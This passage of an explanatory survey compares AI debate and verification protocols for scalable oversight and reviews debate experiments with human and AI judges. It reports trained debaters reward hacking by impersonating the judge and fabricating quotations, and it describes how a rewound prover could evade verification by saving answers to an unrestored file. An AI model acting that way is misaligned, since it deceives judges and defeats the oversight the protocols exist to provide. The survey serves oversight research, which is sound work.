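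Bob's size is on the order of *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η² steps, each of which may run Alice's strategy once. With ten sub-claims per level (*q* = 10), 2^(3*q*) is about a billion. η must also be smaller than 1/*r*^(*d*+1), or it would hide the difference between honest and dishonest play. The theorem is therefore about very large trees with few sub-claims at each level, where searching the whole tree would take even more steps.

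The guarantee is also weaker than the one for doubly-efficient debate. It holds on average over a set of questions, so Alice may still get away with a wrong answer to some of them. Alice's strategy has to be fixed first, and Bob's depends on it, which makes the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he has time to adapt.

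### Choosing which sub-claim to check

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which ones are true. Bob calculates how easily errors in those answers could overturn her conclusion. If the conclusion is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, so he doesn't need to know which ones are false. The debate then continues on that sub-claim.

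The measure is called fractional block sensitivity. A set *B* of sub-claims is sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in *B* would reverse her conclusion. Each sensitive set has a weight *w*_*B* of at least 0, and for each sub-claim, the weights of the sensitive sets that contain it must add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity *r* is the largest total weight possible under these conditions.

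This is a linear program, and every linear program has a counterpart, called its dual, with the same optimal value. In the dual, each sub-claim *i* has a weight *t*_*i* of at least 0, and the weights within every sensitive set must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is again *r*. Bob uses the weights that reach this minimum, picking sub-claim *i* with probability *t*_*i*/*r*.

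Suppose Alice claims that most papers on a subject support some conclusion, and says that two-thirds of them do. If her claim is false, at most half support it, so she has lied about at least one-sixth of all the papers. These lies are among the two-thirds that she listed as supporting it. A random check within that group finds one with probability at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4,

so *r* = 4.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion. At least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong for the majority to disappear. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so any set of errors that overturns the conclusion has a weight of at least 1. The weights of all 66 papers add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. Other answers and rules give very different totals.

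| Rule for the conclusion | Alice's answers for 99 sub-claims | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| a majority must be true | all 99 true | about 2 |
| a majority must be true | 66 true | about 3.9 |
| a majority must be true | 50 true | 50 |
| all must be true | all 99 true | 99 |

In the third row, one wrong answer would reverse the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50 papers. With a limit of 4, the protocol rejects this argument even if it is correct. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable because people's judgments of individual papers are uncertain, and a conclusion that depends on every one of them deserves suspicion. But the limit also excludes ordinary mathematical proofs, in which every step has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in a form that a computer can check, and use debate only for the rest.

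To see why Bob's choice works, suppose Alice's current claim is false, and let *B* be the set of sub-claims that she answered wrongly. Correcting all of them would flip her conclusion to the true one, so *B* is sensitive. Its weight is at least 1 out of a total of at most *r*, so Bob picks a sub-claim from *B* with probability at least 1/*r*. If he does, Alice has to defend a false claim at the next level. After *d* levels, the chance that she is defending a false claim in front of the human judge is at least 1/*r*^*d*.

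With 99 sub-claims per level, three levels and *r* = 4, this chance is at least 1 in 64 (4³). The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom, and if only one were a lie, a random choice would have a 1 in 970,299 chance of finding it.

A single debate still usually fails to expose the lie, so the parties repeat the debate. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she was wrong. After 293 debates, the chance that a false claim survives them all is below 1%. In general, on the order of *r*^*d* · log *n* debates reduce this chance below 1/*n*^*c* for any fixed *c*, where *n* is the length of the question. The debates can run in parallel because Bob chooses independently in each, so repetition adds no rounds.

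In this example, Alice writes 297 sub-claims per debate, or about 87,000 in total, and the human judge answers 293 questions. This is much less work than going through the whole tree, but answering 293 questions to settle one may still take a lot of the judge's time.

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, the best choice whatever the other debater does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and an honest Bob exposes every false claim with high probability after enough debates. This holds for each question separately, without Bob having to adapt to a particular Alice, unlike in prover-estimator debate.

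However, Bob's calculation can be difficult, because *q* sub-claims may have nearly 2^*q* sensitive sets, and each set adds a condition to his linear program. A majority vote is easy because all the sub-claims with the same answer play the same role, but Bob might not be able to do the calculation for 99 sub-claims combined by a complicated rule.

### The three protocols compared

For a tree of depth *d* in which each claim splits into *q* sub-claims, writing out the whole argument can take on the order of *q*^*d* steps. The comparison below omits constant factors.

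| | Doubly-efficient debate with cross-examination | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity-based debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds per debate | 1 | about *d* | about *d* |
| Alice's part of the transcript | the whole argument, up to *q*^*d* steps | *dq* sub-claims | *dq* sub-claims with answers |
| Bob's part of the transcript | a pointer to one step | 2^*q* probabilities per level | one choice per level |
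| Debaters' work per debate | enough to run the whole argument | *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*³/η² runs of Alice's strategy | Alice answers *dq* sub-claims, Bob solves *d* linear programs |
| Number of debates | 1 | *r*^*d* for a useful training signal | *r*^*d* · log *n* for a reliable verdict |
| Human questions per debate | constant | 1 | 1 |
| Guarantee | every question | average over questions | every question |

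The first column assumes that people's judgments don't vary. If the whole argument is short enough to write out, doubly-efficient debate is the best choice, because it needs one round and very little human time, and the argument doesn't have to be stable. In the example with 99 sub-claims, doubly-efficient debate would take one human question, but the debaters would have to work through 970,299 claims. Prover-estimator debate isn't feasible there, because Bob would have to state 2⁹⁹ probabilities per level.

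### Why fewer checks are not enough

Li and colleagues also prove that, for a given tree of sub-claims, no protocol can do much better than theirs. They combine Bob and the judge into a single checker that sees the whole tree and may exchange any messages with Alice. The only limit is on how many questions it puts to human judgment. If *r* is the sensitivity at every level and the checker's error is at most ε, it needs at least

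(1 − 2ε) · *r*^*d*

questions. With *r* = 4, *d* = 3 and an error of 1%, this is 63, compared with 293 for their protocol.

The count includes judgments that Bob predicts himself, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks a constant number of questions but Bob first works through the whole argument and makes many predictions. Human time can therefore fall below *r*^*d*, although the total work of looking for the error can't.

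The one-level case shows why. Suppose that 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion in one case, and that in a second case 17 of those 66, chosen at random, don't. Only 49 papers then support it, which is no longer a majority. A checker that looks at *m* of the 66 papers finds one of the altered ones with probability at most *m* · 17/66, or about *m*/4. If it finds none, it has seen the same evidence in both cases and gives the same verdict. With *d* levels, the same argument gives a probability of about *m*/*r*^*d*. So for any checker, some change to the human judgments reverses the top claim but affects only places where the checker rarely looks.

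The proof needs every claim at the bottom of the tree to lead to a different question. If they all led to the same one, a single answer would settle them all. The bound also applies to a particular tree, so Alice may be able to do better by finding a less sensitive argument for the same claim.

Most importantly, the proof treats human judgment as a black box. It changes some answers and leaves the rest unchanged, which makes sense only if an answer to one question reveals nothing about the answers to others. Shamir's protocol avoids such limits by using the structure of the formula. Doing the same here would require reading the "code" behind human judgment, which Li and colleagues find implausible.

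Real judgments aren't completely unrelated, though. Someone who rejects one study for having no control group will probably reject another for the same reason. Li and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would allow a more efficient debate. Their bound also assumes Alice can use any strategy, so Bob might be able to exploit limits on her computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* shows that suitable assumptions about the oracle or the computation can make the second debater unnecessary.

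## One prover when the computation depends on human judgments

Debate assumes two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of them honest. A protocol with a single prover needs neither assumption. One prover is enough for a computation that consults an oracle if the result stays correct when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong, or if the oracle is a polynomial, but it isn't enough for all such computations. When one prover is enough, the number of rounds depends mainly on how the verifier makes the prover stick to one set of answers.

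### Why one wrong answer can be enough

Suppose a computation asks an oracle a million yes-or-no questions and outputs 1 if the number of "yes" answers is odd. A cheating prover picks one question at random, pretends the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise behaves exactly like an honest prover. Its claim about the output is false, but all its messages are consistent with an oracle that differs from the real one only on that question. The verifier notices only if it asks the oracle that question. If it asks 1,000 questions, it misses the lie at least 99.9% of the time.

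This cheater does no more work than an honest prover, so it doesn't help to assume that cheaters have limited computing power. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that, in the random oracle model (ROM), no protocol can verify all computations that query the oracle while doing far less work than running them. The theorem covers interactive protocols and protocols that are sound only against efficient provers, so neither extra rounds nor cryptography can avoid this limit.

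### Robust computations

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi avoid the impossibility by requiring the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether a contract is fair, 700 say yes, and the output is "fair" if more than 500 do. If 199 yes votes changed to no, 501 would remain, so this result tolerates errors in up to 19.9% of the answers. A single wrong answer changes the output of the odd-or-even computation.

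A wrong "no" to "does the contract set a deadline?" may change which questions come next. The definition counts only answers that are wrong for the question actually asked, so true answers to the new follow-up questions don't count as errors.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgments, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single judgment means little. They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust.

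Redundancy works better against random mistakes than against a prover who chooses where to lie. If each of the 1,000 questions in the odd-or-even computation is put to 101 people, a prover can reverse the result by changing 51 of the answers to one question, which is about one in 2,000 of the 101,000 answers. To catch errors that rare, the verifier would need thousands of spot checks, more than the 1,000 questions in the original computation. Redundancy therefore doesn't help when every question matters. Chen and colleagues leave open which tasks it does help.

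### Four protocols compared

In the table, *D* is the depth of the circuit and *n* is the length of the input. The oracle questions fall into *d* levels, and a question can depend only on answers from lower levels. The questions are non-adaptive if there is just one level. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors, except for the log *n* in the last row.

| Setting | Rounds | Oracle queries | Sound against |
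|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, non-adaptive questions | *D* | 1/ε | all provers |
| Robust, *d* levels of questions | *dD* | *d*/ε | all provers |
| Robust, any number of levels, hashed answers | constant | 1/ε | efficient provers |
| Low-degree oracle, not necessarily robust | log *n* | 1 | efficient provers |

A protocol that is sound against all provers needs on the order of 1,000 rounds for a circuit of depth 100 with ten levels of questions, while one that uses hashing needs a constant number.

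### Checking the questions as well as the answers

The non-adaptive protocol uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier is only required to reject inputs that are far from every correct input. Here the input is the list of all the questions in the computation, with their answers. Only the prover has this list.

1. The parties run a proof of proximity for the claim that the list leads to the stated output. At the end, the verifier knows which entries it needs to see.
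2. The prover sends those entries. The verifier puts each question to the oracle and compares the answers.
3. The prover shows that the computation really asks these questions, using Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol for delegated computation.

Step 3 restricts the prover to sending entries from the true list. Without it, the prover could send a true answer to the wrong question, such as a judgment about a harmless clause in place of a dangerous one. If the stated output is false, robustness guarantees that the true list is far from every list that would produce this output, so the proof of proximity fails.

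Robustness reduces the number of oracle queries, but it saves less work overall because relying on more of it can lengthen the transcript. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the transcript is as long as εℓ*D* + 1/ε questions, where ℓ is the number of questions in the computation. With a million questions, depth 100 and ε = 0.1, the verifier asks the oracle on the order of ten questions, but the transcript is as long as ten million. A 0.1-robust computation is also 0.0001-robust, so the verifier can use ε = 0.0001 instead. This shortens the transcript to the length of about 20,000 questions but raises the number of oracle queries to about 10,000.

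### Why each level adds rounds

Step 3 requires that the questions depend only on the input. Suppose the first level asks people whether each clause of a contract is doubtful, and the second level asks how the doubtful clauses work together. The wording of a second-level question then depends on many first-level answers, more than the verifier can check.

The protocol handles this by recursion. After the first proof of proximity, the verifier picks some second-level entries. The prover then gives a second proof of proximity, showing that the questions in those entries follow from the list of first-level answers. At the end of this proof, the verifier picks some first-level entries. These entries depend only on the input, so step 3 works for them.

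This simple recursion has a gap because a proof of proximity tolerates a few wrong entries. The final output is robust to them, but the wording of a second-level question may not be, since one altered first-level answer can add a clause to it. The prover could wait to see which second-level questions the verifier picks, and then choose a slightly altered first-level list that justifies the wording it prefers. A proof of proximity requires the second-level list to be fixed in advance, and in this case it would not be.

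To close the gap, the prover first sends a checksum of the list for each level. A small example shows how a short checksum can fix the contents of a list. Suppose a list has seven yes-or-no answers, with positions numbered in binary from 001 to 111. The checksum has three digits, and each is 1 if an odd number of the "yes" positions have a 1 in that place, and 0 otherwise. If only the answers at positions 3 (011) and 5 (101) are "yes", the checksum is 110. Changing the answer at position 6 (110) gives 000, and changing any other single answer gives a checksum different from both.

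The true list and the seven lists that differ from it in one place therefore have eight different checksums. Once the prover has sent a three-bit checksum, at most one of these eight lists still fits. Any two lists with the same checksum differ in at least three places. Unlike a hash, this method works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, because the proof of proximity rules out lists far from the true one and the checksum leaves at most one nearby. The actual protocol uses longer checksums based on Reed–Solomon codes, which tolerate more wrong entries.

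Each proof of proximity must also show that the lists match their checksums. The soundness argument starts at the first level, where the verifier has checked the entries against the input and the oracle, so the checksum leaves only one possible list. This list determines the second-level questions, and so on up to the output. A cheating prover can still commit to a slightly wrong list on each level. The protocol allows an error of ε/*d* per level, so the total stays within the ε that the computation can tolerate. Smaller tolerances need more spot checks, so the number of oracle queries grows with *d*.

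The proofs can't run in parallel, because each one is about entries that the verifier picks at the end of the previous proof. With *d* levels and about *D* rounds per proof, the total is about *dD* rounds.

### Fixing all levels at once with a hash

A hash removes the need for recursion. The prover hashes the whole list, across all levels, and sends the hash to the verifier. It then uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a list with this hash that is consistent with the computation and leads to the stated output. Finally, the verifier has the prover reveal 2/ε random entries and checks their answers with the oracle.

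With ε = 0.1, the verifier checks 20 entries. If more than 10% of the answers are wrong, all 20 are right with probability at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and repeating the protocol reduces this further. The number of rounds is constant regardless of the number of levels. As with any hashed proof, the guarantee covers only provers who can't find two lists with the same hash.

### Oracles that are polynomials

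Cryptography can also replace robustness if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, and the prover reveals the values of both polynomials there. The verifier sends the first value to the oracle as a question and compares the reply with the second value.

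If any answer is wrong, the answer polynomial differs from the correct one, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points. With a million questions and an oracle of degree ten, they agree at no more than ten million points. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, a single oracle query at a random point therefore checks all the answers, with a probability below 10⁻³⁰ of missing an error.

The oracle must answer at points that don't correspond to any real question. A database can do this after a standard conversion into a polynomial, but people can't judge a clause that is a mathematical blend of other clauses. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. The protocol doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because a random oracle has no such structure. Barbara and colleagues contrast their result with other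 oracle models, in which researchers have built succinct proofs.

### Restoring the prover before every question

Checksums and hashes both stop the prover from adapting its answers to the verifier's choices. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), Guan, Kalai, Rothblum and Xi do this by erasing the prover's memory of those choices. A verifier that controls the machine running an AI model can save the model's state and restore it before each question. They call this a rewindable interactive proof.

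The method starts from an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover sends long messages over several rounds and the verifier reads only a few symbols of each. ("Oracle" refers to this way of reading the messages.) The long messages are a practical problem, so most deployed systems have the prover hash them.

With rewinding, the prover computes each long message but doesn't send it. To read any symbol of the message, the verifier restores the prover to its state just after computing the message and asks for that symbol.

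Suppose a check passes if three bits of a message contain an even number of 1s. A prover that remembers its first two answers can always choose the third so that the check passes. If it is restored to a saved state before each question, it has no record of the earlier questions or answers, so its reply depends only on that state and the current question. Its possible replies from that state form a fixed table, as if it had written the message down. A rewound prover, even one with unlimited computing power, therefore has no better chance of cheating than one that sends every message in full.

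Two provers who can't communicate could serve the same purpose as rewinding, but less efficiently. The verifier would ask one prover all the questions and ask the other just one of them, chosen at random. If the original proof has 100 questions and its verifier rejects false claims two-thirds of the time, rewinding preserves that rate, but the two-prover version only guarantees a rejection rate of at least 0.67%.

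To verify a robust computation, the prover records the value of every gate, including the oracle's answers, and encodes the record with an error-correcting code. The verifier checks that the record fits the circuit and the stated output. It then samples about 1.8/ε oracle questions, recovers them and their answers from the record, and checks those answers against the real oracle's. The record covers all levels at once, so the number of rounds doesn't depend on *d* or the circuit's depth.

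If *N* is the size of the circuit plus the lengths of its input and output, one run has the following costs:

- on the order of log *N* rounds
- communication on the order of 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors
- on the order of 1/ε oracle queries
- prover time linear in *N*, plus about 1/ε
- verifier time about equal to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε

A false claim passes one run with probability at most 1/3, and 26 runs reduce this below 2⁻⁴⁰. Before the first run, the verifier has to process the circuit once, which takes time roughly linear in *N*. It can reuse the result for later inputs to the same circuit.

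The transcript length no longer includes the term εℓ*D*. The prover still keeps the long record in memory but doesn't send it. For a million questions, depth 100 and ε = 0.1, the parties exchange on the order of ten field elements, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Tests with up to 67 million questions

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an oracle modelled on the judge in the 2018 debate experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The oracle is a small classifier that takes six pixels of an image and returns whether they suggest a given digit. It identifies the right digit for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. Each test circuit queries the oracle on many random views of one image and outputs whether a majority support the digit.

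The circuits had between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ oracle gates, and each run had a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰. The median circuit tolerated errors in 30% to 32% of the answers at every size. If ε is 0.31, 77 random checks bring the chance of missing a larger share of errors below 2⁻⁴¹, which leaves the rest of the 2⁻⁴⁰ for other parts of the protocol. The runs used a median of about 76 oracle queries at every circuit size. The table gives medians, with running times calculated from the reported ratios.

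| Questions in the circuit | Oracle queries by the verifier | Running the circuit directly | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 0.45 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 65,536 | 76 | 0.015 ms | 0.7 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.1 ms | 58 ms |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.8 ms | 1.5 ms | 230 ms |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 ms | 1.9 ms | 910 ms |

The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million questions. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation on the larger circuits. Both comparisons put the protocol at a disadvantage, because the classifier's answers had been computed in advance and each oracle query was a table lookup. If a person needed one second per question, answering 67 million questions would take more than two years without a break, while answering 80 would take 80 seconds.

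The tests measure the resources the protocol uses and don't show that the protocol is needed for this task. As Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could estimate a majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. The protocol is useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the test circuits did neither. The 50 images were also selected for robustness, with a minimum robustness of 1/8 at the smallest circuit size.

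In a second test, they compared rewinding with hashing on a computation without an oracle. They took Flock, a fast proof system for checking batches of hash computations, and replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding. The prover became 1.8 to 2.1 times faster because it no longer had to hash its messages or finish encoding the parts that the verifier never read.

It could also use weaker security settings, because a cheater gets only one attempt per run, unlike with the Fiat-Shamir method. Part of the speedup therefore comes from interaction, which a protocol with hashed messages could also use.

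### What the verifier has to assume

The verifier relies on robustness but doesn't check it. In the MNIST tests, the researchers could calculate ε exactly because they had all the answers. In practice, a verifier who overestimates ε makes too few spot checks and may accept a false claim. In Li and colleagues' debates, the opponent checks for fragility by calculating the fractional block sensitivity. Rewindable proofs require robustness only on the given input, whereas *How to Avoid Debate* requires it on every input, which rules out a majority vote that is nearly tied on some of them.

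An honest prover also needs to know the oracle's answers exactly, which may be a problem if the oracle is a person whose judgments the prover has to predict. If the prover predicts each answer with 99% accuracy and the verifier checks 76 of them, all the checked answers match only 47% of the time, so the verifier would reject a true claim more often than not. A rule that allowed a few mismatches could fix this, but it would need more samples and a new soundness analysis.

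All these protocols require a description of the computation. For a contract, someone must decide which questions to ask people and how to combine the answers before a prover can show that the combined result is "fair". Chen and colleagues leave open what a verifier could do without such a description, for example when people don't know how to do the task themselves.

Rewinding also requires the saved state to include everything the prover can remember. If an AI model can write its earlier answers to a file that the verifier doesn't restore, it can read them later and adapt, and the guarantee no longer holds. The saved state must also include the source of any random choices. The theorems and timings leave out the work of saving and restoring, but the verifier restores the prover before every query, and for a large model this means copying its state each time.

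## Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers have mostly tested very short debates, with mixed results from adding a third turn. One answer and one critique give most of the benefit when the judge is capable and checks what it reads. Adding a rebuttal can help a judge who is easily fooled, but it did harm in at least one set of tasks. These results are hard to compare with the theory because debates with more turns usually also give the judge more text and more evidence.

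### The MNIST game at two lengths

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2018, using the MNIST handwritten digits. Two debaters see a digit that the judge can't. One argues for the right label and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing one pixel until the judge has seen four or six. They can't lie about a pixel, but they can pick misleading ones.

The judge is a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained beforehand on random pixels. The debaters are not trained. They choose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game and using the judge's network to determine how each would end.

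In the main version, the liar must name its label before the first pixel is revealed. It may try all nine wrong labels in separate games, and the honest debater gets credit for an image only if it wins all nine. In the other version, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so it can switch labels during the game. The debate figures below average over games in which the honest debater moves first and games in which the liar does.

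| How the judge gets the pixels | 4 pixels | 6 pixels | Gain from two more pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% | 11.2 points |
| Debate, liar can change its story | 59.7% | 74.4% | 14.7 points |
| Debate, liar commits to a label | 85.2% | 88.9% | 3.7 points |

Two more pixels raise accuracy in every row, but making the liar commit raises it more, so a four-pixel debate with commitment is more accurate than a six-pixel debate without it. With commitment, the honest debater also wins about three percentage points more often when it moves second, which is nearly as much as the two extra pixels add.

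Irving and colleagues trained a separate judge for each length and gave the four-pixel judge more training, so the table doesn't show how much a single judge would gain from seeing more pixels. They give no margins of error. With 10,000 test images, sampling error should be below one percentage point, but retraining a judge might change the result by more than that.

Irving and colleagues also played an informal game with people, in which the debaters argue in ordinary language about whether a hidden photo shows a cat or a dog. Each debater may reveal one pixel per debate. If Alice claims that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal that pixel and win, so his silence amounts to agreement. They found it extremely difficult to lie in this game but published no measurements.

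### Early studies with written questions

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates with human debaters and judges. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Neither kind of debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy. The two kinds were tested in separate studies, so the results don't directly measure what the second turn added.

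Later studies mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debate worked better than consultancy with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 as the debater. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the passage from the judge, but used language models as debaters. They found that debate helped and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge strong ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

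Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage in the hidden-passage studies shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from debaters quoting useful evidence, not from the judge reasoning better. A longer debate might help in these studies simply because the judge sees more of the passage.

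### Removing the rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the judge the whole task and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule for transforming coloured grids. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, which is the same model in a different role, says whether it agrees. Both then argue over two rounds, writing at the same time in each, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct.

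In a shorter version of the debate, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's opening position. The two versions gave statistically indistinguishable results on all three pairs of models for which debate helped. The judge reached the same verdict in both versions on 94% to 99% of the 120 puzzles.

The score is macro-F1, which averages a score for recognizing correct solutions and a score for recognizing wrong ones. A judge who always gives the same verdict scores badly. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

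| Debater and judge | Task | Full debate compared with consultancy | Judge checks, one critique | Judge checks, with rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 points | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 points | 16% | 31% |
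| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points | 25% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the last two differences are not. The first gain falls to 7.3 points when the judge is given a simpler prompt, so its size is uncertain.

In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, so the judge had little to learn from it. The judges also tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. They checked about twice as often when they saw rebuttals, but this didn't make them more accurate. The checking rates for code are rough estimates because they come from only about 20 transcripts for each type of outcome.

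The tasks may explain why one critique was enough. If a program is wrong, the critic can name an input on which it fails, and a competent judge can confirm this without hearing from the proposer again. In terms of the polynomial hierarchy, a solution and a counterexample take two turns. A third turn would matter for a harder type of question, or if the judge believed false counterexamples. These tasks also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, where the critic knows that there is an error but can't find it.

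### Adding a rebuttal during training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that are easier to fool. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model learns from the verdicts of another, the judge. The first model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving its answers, which is called reward hacking.

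The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the one-turn version, Alice gave a solution. A second turn added Bob's criticism, and a third added Alice's reply. The same model played both roles. The judge decided only whether Alice's final answer was correct, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

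With the standard judge, the model at its best point in training solved 72.6% of new problems with one turn and 74.7% with two. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. The lower ends of the 95% intervals were 71.7%, 73.7% and 75.9%, but these are probably too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The second turn had a larger benefit later in training. With one turn, Alice learned to impersonate the judge in her solutions and to declare problems flawed, and her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. With two turns, her accuracy stayed near its peak. A third turn gave no further advantage in preliminary tests with this judge.

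The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The judge's ability to tell right from wrong and Alice's accuracy now both improved with each added turn, from one to three. With three turns, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge with two.

When Alice had no rebuttal, Bob had learned to bluff by making up quotations from her solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question, and the weakened judge often believed him. The rebuttal let Alice answer, and the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. This exchange is a short example of the chains of false refutations that a debate with a fallible judge has to resolve. The debaters didn't become more honest, though, and Alice also started using capital letters and accusing Bob.

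In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment compared the same three formats without training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. At the end of each debate, a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as the judge and estimated how likely the proposer was to be right. The researchers then picked the solutions that scored best with the judge and checked whether they were correct. Picking the best of a larger sample imitates stronger training.

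The main test used 28 questions from three sources, chosen because Sonnet 4.6 usually got them wrong or was unreliable on them.

| Task | Adding a critique | Adding a rebuttal as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | more accurate | more accurate again |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | more accurate | more accurate again |
| miniF2F in Lean (formal proofs) | more accurate | less accurate |

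On the proofs, the rebuttal raised the proposer's win rate but lowered accuracy, so it seems to have helped the proposer defend wrong answers. The pattern was similar for another 30 questions picked at random from those that Sonnet sometimes got right. The results for each task are tentative because there were so few questions, and they could change with different prompts.

The debaters had no private reasoning, which may have made the critic look worse. The critic often listed several supposed flaws and took them back before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. A debater that could think before writing might need fewer words and perhaps fewer turns.

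Trying longer debates this way is expensive. For each question, three turns take about 52,500 calls to the debater and cost roughly $500. A fourth turn with 20 replies to each rebuttal would take about a million more calls.

### A fixed format with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, kept debate length constant. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge read at most 600 words. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", and the judge chose between two statements. The study included 507 human participants across five experiments.

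Human judges chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). About half were expected to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. In the consultancy condition, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% afterwards).

The improvement is large, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way. The experiment gives some evidence that a 600-word debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but it can't show whether 200 or 1,200 words would have worked better.

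AI judges that had not been prompted to hold a particular belief gave mixed results with the same format. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068). The best number of turns may depend on the judge, as it did in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

Adding judges is another way to use human time. When groups of people cast votes with different weights, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028), the highest with human judges. Judges can work in parallel, so adding them need not lengthen the debate as adding turns does.

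### Shorter transcripts and early stopping

Kenton and colleagues limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different training runs and found similar accuracy with all three limits. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate because the judge preferred longer text. A limit prevented this but could also keep him from explaining a subtle error. Alice's solution had no word limit, so these results apply only to the length of the critiques, not the whole transcript.

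*MADRAG* (2026) describes a system for scoring essays in which an advocate argues in the essay's favour, a skeptic replies, and a judge gives the score. One round gave more stable results than two. A short exchange also worked better than two separate threads joined together, probably because the judge had to resolve contradictions between the threads. But when the judge saw only the skeptic's arguments, its scores had almost no agreement with the reference scores, so a shorter transcript is useful only if it keeps both sides.

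This is different from summarizing a finished debate. A summary leaves out things the debaters have already responded to, and whoever writes it decides which objections the judge will see. If a debater writes it, the other debater needs a chance to correct it, which adds a turn. If a third party writes it, the judge has to trust that party too.

A debate could also stop early if the judge already has enough information to decide. Carro and colleagues found that human judges who were very confident after the debate were more often right, and that those who started out less confident gained more from the debate. The judge's confidence might therefore help decide whether to continue. But a debater who knew this could try to make the judge confident before the opponent raised their best objection. Continuing until one side resigns, as in the holiday debate, avoids this problem but depends on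 the losing debater giving up.

### What changes along with the number of turns

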